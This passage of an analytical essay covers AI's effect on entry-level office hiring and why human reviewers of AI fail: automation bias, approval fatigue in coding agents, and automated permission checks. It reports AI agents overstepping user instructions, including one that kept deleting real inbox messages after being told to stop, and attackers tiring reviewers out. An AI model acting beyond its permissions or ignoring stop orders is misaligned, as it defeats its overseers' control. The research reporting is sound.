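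IBM has since promised to hire more beginners. In the autumn of 2025 Krishna said on CNN that while others talked of layoffs and hiring freezes, "we are the opposite", and that IBM would probably take on more graduates over the next year than in the past few. A week later IBM announced that it would cut a "low single-digit percentage" of its workforce. Fore (2025), in *IBM’s CEO admits Gen Z’s hiring nightmare is real*, calculates that even 1 per cent would be about 2,700 people. The layoffs weaken Krishna's contrast with other companies, but they don't contradict his hiring plan, since a company can hire graduates while it dismisses other people, and IBM expected its American headcount to stay roughly flat.

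IBM then announced a plan to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* describes AI handling more of the routine coding and documentation, while recruits would check its output for quality and bias and meet clients much earlier in their careers. This promise sounds easier to check than the 2017 principles, but the article gives no starting figure, so the increase could be small.

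### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that replaced people too quickly. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said its AI chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. He later announced a hiring freeze, with AI filling the gaps. The figure of 700 is an estimate of how many people would be needed to answer the chatbot's queries, not a count of people who lost their jobs. Salesforce blurs this distinction in an article on its own workforce, writing that Klarna replaced 700 employees in 2023 and was hiring people again within a year.

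Accounts of the reversal are mostly second-hand. Mitchell writes that Klarna relied too heavily on AI and then reportedly drafted in staff from marketing, engineering and the legal department to answer the phone. A company can get into this position by overestimating what AI can do. Suppose the managers of our 9,000-person department believe that AI can handle 60 per cent of the work, when it can handle only half. They plan for 3,600 people and need 4,500. After a long hiring freeze, only colleagues from other departments can fill the gap.

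However, Klarna does not seem to have gone back to its old way of working. In September 2025, well after the reported change of mind, Burleigh was still describing its AI agents as doing the work of 700 people. By then human agents had returned, but the AI still handled a large share of the queries. The story is good evidence that a company can overestimate its AI, but much weaker evidence that the jobs come back.

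### From assistance to substitution

These cases suggest a common path from a tool that helps people to one that does their work, although none of the companies followed it exactly.

Replacement begins when the tool records the work. Benioff described his 9,000 support staff as "managing, creating, reading, updating, deleting data" in Salesforce's own software. Staff can use these records to look up how a colleague solved the same problem last year, but an AI agent needs them too. Salesforce explains in its annual report that Agentforce bases its answers to customers on the company's own content, and that its data software can make emails, documents and conversations searchable for AI agents. A support engineer who wrote up her cases carefully may have helped to automate them, even if neither she nor her manager planned to. IBM depended less on such records because the rules for a holiday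 request were already written down.

The AI then handles the easy cases. The staff may well welcome this, since few people want to reset passwords all day. At this point the company can accurately describe the AI as relieving them of drudgery. Salesforce's people chief, Nathalie Scardino, said agents were about "releasing us from the routine". But the easy cases also filled a large part of the staff's paid hours.

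Next, the company leaves vacancies open. Nobody has to decide to replace anyone, because a manager who sees shorter queues has no reason to recruit. Salesforce stopped refilling support jobs as its AI handled more conversations. IBM reversed this order in 2023, when it slowed hiring for jobs it thought AI could do in the coming years. Klarna also froze hiring first, then used AI to fill the gaps. An early freeze adds pressure to automate, because a short-handed team will give the AI any case it can plausibly handle.

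The workers who remain handle the exceptions. At Salesforce, they deal with the problems that AI can't resolve, and a separate team studies the quality of its answers. Benioff had told Kahn that every AI needs a human fact-checker, but Agentforce answers routine questions by itself, so this team is not strictly a human in the loop. Klarna differed from this pattern because it apparently kept too few people to handle the exceptions and had to bring some back.

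The set of exceptions can also shrink, so a promise that people will handle the difficult cases lasts only as long as those cases are too difficult for AI. In June 2026 Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly called Intercom, whose AI agent it describes as resolving complex queries "end-to-end". People were supposed to handle such queries. Salesforce bought Fin to sell its technology to other companies, so the purchase doesn't show that Salesforce will cut its own support staff further.

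IBM's plan to hire beginners is the clearest departure from this path, and IBM gave a commercial reason for it. The company quotes its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, as warning that a company that stops investing in beginners will have no pipeline of staff within a few years. People usually learn to handle exceptions by first handling many easy cases, so a company that gives all the easy cases to a machine will eventually run out of experts. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, advises companies to score each task on how much AI speeds it up and how much a person learns from doing it. They can then automate the tasks people learn nothing from and leave the rest to people, even where the machine would be faster.

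## What employment and usage data show

IBM's warning about running out of experienced staff applies to any company that stops hiring beginners. Payroll records covering millions of Americans suggest that many employers are taking that risk. Since late 2022, they have hired fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. The decline is mainly in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI. That finding depends on distinguishing automation from augmentation in practice, and Anthropic supplied the labels.

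### How Anthropic labels conversations

Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its AI model, Claude. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) explained that it asks Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how much autonomy the user gave the AI. The index matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a catalogue of what American occupations involve, and Claude labels each conversation as automation, augmentation or neither.

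Automation means the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) gave the examples of telling Claude to translate a document, and of having it edit an email and then asking for a more casual version. Augmentation means collaboration in which the AI complements the user's abilities. The email example is borderline, because the user still decides the tone and when the message is good enough to send, and could fairly call Claude her assistant.

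The series began with 57 per cent augmentation and 43 per cent automation across more than 4 million conversations, according to a summary of Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026). The marketing news site PPC Land reports that augmentation on Claude.ai, the chat service, was 52 per cent in November 2025 and 53 per cent in February 2026. Chat use has therefore been split fairly evenly between the two, and changes of a few points mean little because Anthropic keeps revising its methods.

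Businesses often use Claude through its programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. PPC Land describes companies using it to monitor market positions and propose trades, with little human involvement in each exchange. The share of automation in API traffic fell sharply between November and February, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic (2026) reported in March only that augmentation had risen slightly in both chat and API traffic.

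The chat figures probably also cover a shrinking share of Claude's work, since its use as an agent on long tasks is growing quickly. In the June edition, Anthropic compared chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, with Claude Code, its coding agent. People writing a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while those using Claude Code typed one prompt. On a five-point scale of AI autonomy, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. A writer can therefore go from collaborating to delegating just by switching products, and the chat figure of 53 per cent would not reflect that change.

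### Whose work the labels describe

Anthropic labels a conversation as augmentation or automation by how the user works with Claude, but the person who loses work may be someone else. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other kinds of work. If a manager spends an afternoon going back and forth with Claude over a brochure she would once have given to a junior copywriter, the conversation counts as augmentation even though the copywriter has lost that work. A programmer who hands Claude a dull batch of tests is automating, but his own job may improve as a result.

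The users who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and their chances of finding new work. Only 10 per cent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing theirs. The respondents were frequent Claude users, and about 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematical jobs, so their confidence is a poor guide to how other workers feel. Their fears for junior colleagues, however, fit the brochure example rather well.

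Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers. It chose the categories, and its own model applies them to transcripts that outsiders can't read. It isn't clear which result would suit the company, because customers pay for automation and the public prefers augmentation. The June edition leans towards the more reassuring interpretation. It notes that users stay involved in conversations about highly paid work, and that if this continues, "the pattern looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing". But Anthropic also publishes its data, and economists have used it to reach a much less reassuring conclusion.

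### "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They first published their results in August 2025 and have since extended them to June 2026. They followed a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees, and sorted occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. They then measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

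Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If each group had started with 100 workers, the more exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, a gap of 19 per cent, which is the study's headline figure. The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15 per cent.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly diverged. Employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth. The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives both findings equal prominence in its title.

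The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Young programmers who already have jobs are therefore fairly secure, but those looking for their first job will find it harder to get one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's labels to estimate how employment in each occupation varied with automation, augmentation and overall use of Claude, accounting for all three at once. Where automation was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Higher augmentation had no clear association with employment growth for this age group, but was associated with slightly faster growth, of about 2 points, for workers in their forties. With Anthropic's newer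 data, the result for automation is nearly as strong, but the pattern for augmentation is less clear.

This is the best evidence that the distinction between augmenting and automating matters for jobs and isn't only company rhetoric. But it is a correlation across occupations, so it can't show that a particular employer would have hired more beginners if its staff had used AI differently.

### What else could explain the gap

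Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version came out. Most of the objections concern other things that happened to young office workers around the same time.

Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a correction should have stopped when relative employment returned to its old level in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years. That is a good answer to the pandemic explanation, but a weaker one to the possibility that something other than AI was already making these jobs scarcer.

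Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. The estimate stays almost the same after controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and some of the most sensitive work, such as construction, has little exposure to AI. However, the available measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office employers.

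Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work, which may make employers reluctant to hire people who need training. Accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link with AI in their data, but it makes little difference in the payroll data. There, the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk.

Education is a harder problem for the study. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from about 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it drops to 6 and could be zero. They point out that AI is good at the codified knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. They may be right, but these data can't distinguish AI's effect from some other problem affecting young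 graduates.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could again be zero. The two sources' results are very similar for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. So the 19 per cent figure describes ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms, and probably overstates the gap nationally.

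Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, also used Anthropic's usage data in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found no detectable effect on employment, but they did find slower growth in real wages, mostly among the lowest earners. They compared whole occupations, which could hide job losses confined to people under 26. The two studies' results on pay are harder to reconcile.

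Some evidence points to AI in particular. Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labour force. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe all their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

### The firms that spend most on AI

Studies of employers show more favorable results than studies of occupations. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, followed 21,559 American firms that use Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. They matched each firm's payments to AI vendors with employment histories that Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, compiles from online profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months.

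The top third of adopters by spending per employee paid about $34 per employee a month. Over the two years after adoption, they averaged about 10 per cent more staff than comparable firms that had not yet adopted, and 12 per cent more entry-level staff. They even had about 6 per cent more people in customer service. The lighter spenders, who paid less than $3, saw no significant change.

The effect of AI on a firm is hard to isolate because firms that buy it differ from those that don't. Adopters were already growing faster, and 34 per cent had venture capital funding, versus under 10 per cent of firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms that adopted later and then spent at a similar rate. This removes much of the difference, but firms also choose when to adopt. For example, a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI and hire engineers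 at the same time because it can now afford both.

Before adoption, lighter spenders' headcount did not differ significantly from the comparison group's, but heavy spenders' did in 3 of the 11 months tested. The growth also built up gradually, from almost nothing to about 20 per cent after a year. The researchers think this was because firms were learning to use the tools, but headcount would grow in much the same way at a start-up spending its new funding.

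The heavy spenders were also small, with 27 employees on average. Together they employed about 44,000 people just before adoption, while the lighter spenders employed roughly 770,000. Even if AI caused all the growth, about 95 per cent of employees at the AI-buying firms in this study worked where it had no detectable effect on headcount.

Both studies may be right, since small technology companies could be using AI to expand and hiring beginners while larger employers hire fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some young workers may be moving to new firms outside ADP's records. In a survey described by the Atlanta Fed (2026), 78 per cent of American firms used AI, and their executives reported little impact on employment so far. They expected it to reduce headcount by 1.2 per cent over three years, which most companies could do without dismissing anyone.

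### The jobs nobody was hired for

In November 2026 two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers as writing of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place." The groups extended the 2005–2019 trend, which would have led to about 33.4 million jobs instead of 31.9 million. Starting the trend in a different year would change the estimate.

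White-collar employment has fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of this. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was between 3 and 8 per cent below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it had barely changed.

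Call centres are a sharper test because customer service is among the work that companies have automated most eagerly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, which had not happened once between 2009 and that peak. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely cause.

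The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, is an exception to the worldwide decline. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, though entry-level openings are a weak point, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure covers IT and other office services as well as phone calls. Torsten Slok, who co-wrote the Apollo study, thinks AI is fuelling the growth of offshore call centres, as Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Employment can grow in one country while it falls worldwide if companies move work there from somewhere more expensive.

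Ordinary turnover can absorb a decline of about 5 per cent in almost three years. Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, reports that contact centres are shrinking mainly through attrition and that half of the customer-service leaders in one survey had paused hiring or planned to. Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) presents similar evidence as showing that AI is augmenting these workers rather than replacing them. Of the 321 leaders Gartner surveyed, 55 per cent had kept staffing stable while serving more customers.

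As with Amazon's warehouses, Gartner's heading can be accurate about every current employee even though the extra customers didn't lead to the new jobs they once would have.

Job losses from reduced hiring are the hardest to see. A dismissed worker has a final payslip and may claim unemployment benefit, and the employer must notify the state if the layoff is large enough. A person who was never hired leaves no trace like this, and usually can't know that a vacancy would have existed. If she takes a job in a shop instead, official statistics count her as employed. Such moves help explain why total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2 per cent, even though it fell by 11 per cent in the exposed jobs.

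Employers and researchers can only estimate how many such people there are. Researchers compare actual employment with an estimate of what it would have been without AI, based on an old trend or on less exposed jobs, and anyone who dislikes the result can dispute that estimate. A promise that no one will be replaced is therefore easy to keep but a poor guide to how much work will remain, as it was in the offices Weinberg studied.

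### How far to believe claims of augmentation

A company that says AI augments its staff is more likely to be right about people who already work there, particularly experienced ones. Their employment has been stable in jobs exposed to AI, and employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster where people mostly use AI collaboratively. But stable employment doesn't show that the work got better or that people kept control of it.

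The claim is much weaker for the next generation of applicants. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some office jobs, since the gap has kept widening and is largest where people use AI to automate. The size of the reduction is very uncertain. Estimates for the most exposed jobs range from almost nothing in national survey data to nearly a fifth in ADP's payroll data, and one adjustment for education halves the larger figure. These averages also don't show what any one company has done. Employers are anonymous in ADP's records, so the economists can't check whether the companies that bought AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners, or which of them had promised that it would only assist workers.

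## Why human reviewers stop catching the machine's errors

Employment figures don't measure human control of the machine, which companies usually promise by keeping a human in the loop. This reviewer has the formal power to stop any decision, but to use it she needs time to look at the case, information beyond the machine's own conclusion, the skill to judge the case, the authority to say no, and no penalty for doing so. An employer can take away any of these and still keep the approval step.

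Reviewers tend to run short of time first, because companies usually buy the machine to save time. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). Reviewers also lack information when they see only the finished result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise AI agents as they work, because checking the output can't reliably catch the agents' errors. For example, if an agent looks up the wrong customer's payments, its well-written refund message won't reveal the mistake.

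Reviewers lose skill when the machine handles most of the cases. They have less authority if refusing a case only passes it to a manager, who can approve it anyway. Even having to fill in a form can be a penalty for refusing when approving takes one click and the reviewer has an hourly target.

### An invented example

Suppose a reviewer checks 600 decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 48 seconds for each. The system gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and she catches 90 per cent of the 12 errors, so about one gets through. The company then raises her load to 6,000 decisions a day, or 4.8 seconds each. At the same error rate, the system now makes 120 errors a day. If she catches 30 per cent of them, 84 get through.

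The number of decisions has grown tenfold and the number of missed errors seventyfold. If she could still catch 90 per cent of errors, only 12 would get through, so the other 72 come from rushing her. The company can still truthfully say that a person approved every decision. She now overrules the system in 0.6 per cent of cases, down from 1.8 per cent, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the software. Giving every decision 48 seconds again would take ten reviewers, and the company would struggle to justify nine more salaries for a system it bought to save labour.

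### Bainbridge's ironies

More time would not solve the whole problem, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers had automated normal operation and left people to watch for trouble. Like Licklider, she observed that even designers who distrust operators leave them whatever is too hard to automate, and she explained why those operators become worse at the job.

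Reviewers stop catching errors partly because nobody can watch for rare events all day. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. For the same reason, a reviewer's recorded approval is weak evidence that the reviewer paid attention.

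Operators also lose the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with few actions, but if he spends months only monitoring, he may overcorrect like a beginner. He also loses his sense of what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has to act without it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have. IBM gave a similar reason for hiring beginners in 2026.

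The most serious problem in Bainbridge's paper is that the company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors more quickly than a person can, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them. He can judge only whether they look acceptable, and he has little basis for that if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place.

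Her argument does not imply that a plant would be safer without automation. In the invented example, a better system that erred in 0.2 per cent of cases would make 12 errors in 6,000 decisions. Even if the reviewer missed all 12, far fewer errors would get through than the 84 she missed before. Customers would be better off, though the company's statement that a human decides would mean nothing.

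Some of Bainbridge's remedies cost money that automation was supposed to save. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can bring the process back under control.

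### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result from this bias in settings such as aviation. People overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and concluded that attention also explains much of automation bias. An operator with several tasks looks least at the one that usually runs well without help. This is sensible most of the time, which may be why the habit is hard to change. The review found both problems among experts as well as beginners.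 Simple practice didn't remove the complacency, and training or instructions didn't prevent the bias.

More recent evidence suggests that whether a study finds automation bias depends heavily on the people and tasks researchers choose. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to do tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none.

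So a radiologist who reads a scan with AI may well stay alert. But experts in studies usually have one task, while Parasuraman and Manzey worried about reviewers who had several. A company could therefore hire excellent reviewers and still lose the benefit by giving them too many other tasks.

### Human and machine against the better of the two

Pairing a person with a machine can also make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reported the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

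People with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A company can thus be right that AI augments its staff even when it would have made better decisions by using only the machine or only the staff.

| Kind of result | Combination against the better of the two alone |
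|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

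Letting people make the final decision can improve accuracy or reduce it. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. Together they scored 69 per cent. They would have scored 73 by accepting every AI answer, so when they overruled it, they must have been wrong more often than right. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

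This supports Bainbridge's argument that an operator can't usefully check a machine that is better than he is at the same job. It is weaker evidence about today's offices, because the experiments predate current AI agents, their results varied enormously, and they left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone. A company may also have reasons other than accuracy to keep a person. A patient may want someone who can hear her objection, and a court may need someone who can give reasons. But a company that keeps people for these reasons shouldn't assume that they also reduce errors.

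### When an agent's mistakes are hidden

When reviewers check an agent's work, they have more to examine than a single recommendation, including any assumptions the agent made. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked such work. With a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions weren't meaningfully more accurate.

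In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) distinguished between looking busy and overseeing a coding agent. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily noticed the defects that made checks fail, but often missed the others while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

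The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI and heard how this happens in ordinary work. One said they didn't go through much of what the agent did "unless it is not working". Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These people were responding to obvious failures, as Bainbridge had hoped operators would, but such failures are rarer when an agent produces plausible code. Several also sensibly chose to spend little time on unimportant work, but when a defect is silent, they have no warning that the work deserves more.

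### Permission requests in coding agents

The best measurements of approval in everyday use come from Claude Code. By default, it used to keep a human in the loop by asking the programmer before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from the spring of 2026. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected 39 per cent of these plans. Some probably just wanted a different design, but they were evidently reading the plans.

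Most commands are harmless, so a careful programmer might also accept 97 per cent of them. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew that the firm was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

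The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so 13.6 per cent probably understates how often a programmer would protect her own files. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although paid testers may tire sooner than people who care about the result. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because customers get more work done with an agent that stops less often. The company reports that business users of the automated mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

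Human reviewers did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40 per cent of those seven, compared with about 46 per cent for a reviewing model and about 60 per cent for people who had set standing rules.

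The rules failed largely because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked for permission, they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group.

Yan's participants who approved each action answered only 18 requests, while a programmer may answer hundreds in a day. The lighter workload could explain why these participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, though the unwanted actions were also different. Even the best of the three arrangements let through two in five unwanted actions.

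### Why developers ask less often

Many programmers had stopped approving each step before Anthropic changed the default. Its February 2026 study of how people use agents found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, as Blockchain News reports. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text, notes that approvals were originally on by default and some users were just adjusting the product to suit themselves, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people had become careless.

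By June, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Like Joe in Engelbart's report, these users gave up some control, without an employer having to take it from them, because the work went better that way.

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative to repeated approval requests. An automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. Anthropic wanted to reduce approval fatigue and let users leave a large task running without repeated interruptions. In August, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

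Anthropic openly reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A programmer who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the new mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

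Auto mode is therefore probably safer than what many users were doing, but less safe than the review that approval requests were meant to prompt. The human in the loop now sets the task and handles exceptions, while software makes most of the individual decisions.

### Watching and interrupting

The best defence of this change is that experienced users still supervise, but differently. In Anthropic's February study, new users interrupted Claude in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, though experienced users approved fewer individual steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says they step in when something seems unusual. A summary of the study, *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), adds that Anthropic wants policymakers to help people intervene instead of imposing rigid controls.

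In theory, asking a reviewer to approve every action can be less safe than asking her about a few well-chosen ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer who gets 500 is in the habit of approving, so she is more likely to approve a malicious one.

Suppose software selects the 600 riskiest decisions for the reviewer with 6,000 a day, and these contain 100 of the 120 errors. With 48 seconds for each decision, she catches 90 errors, and 30 get through instead of 84. If the software chose 600 decisions at random, they would contain only about 12 errors, and 109 would get through. So the arrangement works only if the software can predict fairly well which of its decisions are wrong.

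The interruption figures are limited evidence that experienced users catch more errors. Someone who approves each step can stop Claude by refusing a request, but someone who has switched off the requests can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users would therefore interrupt more even if they caught no more errors. Some people also don't watch. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

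Reviewers also need enough time to interrupt. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit but can't recall a secret the agent has published. This suggests letting agents work freely on reversible tasks and stopping them before irreversible ones. An engineer called Kai does roughly this in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*. He runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

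*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that having people approve each of an AI agent's actions is "already showing strain", and that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity identify fatigue as a core weakness. The alternatives it lists include reviewing plans before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting the agent partway through. It also cites a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may deliberately tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

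### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't catch the errors may still have to answer for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had little control over what the technology did. Elish added that this can happen without anyone planning it.

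Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in one crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps that would have helped. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. But managers had known about trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

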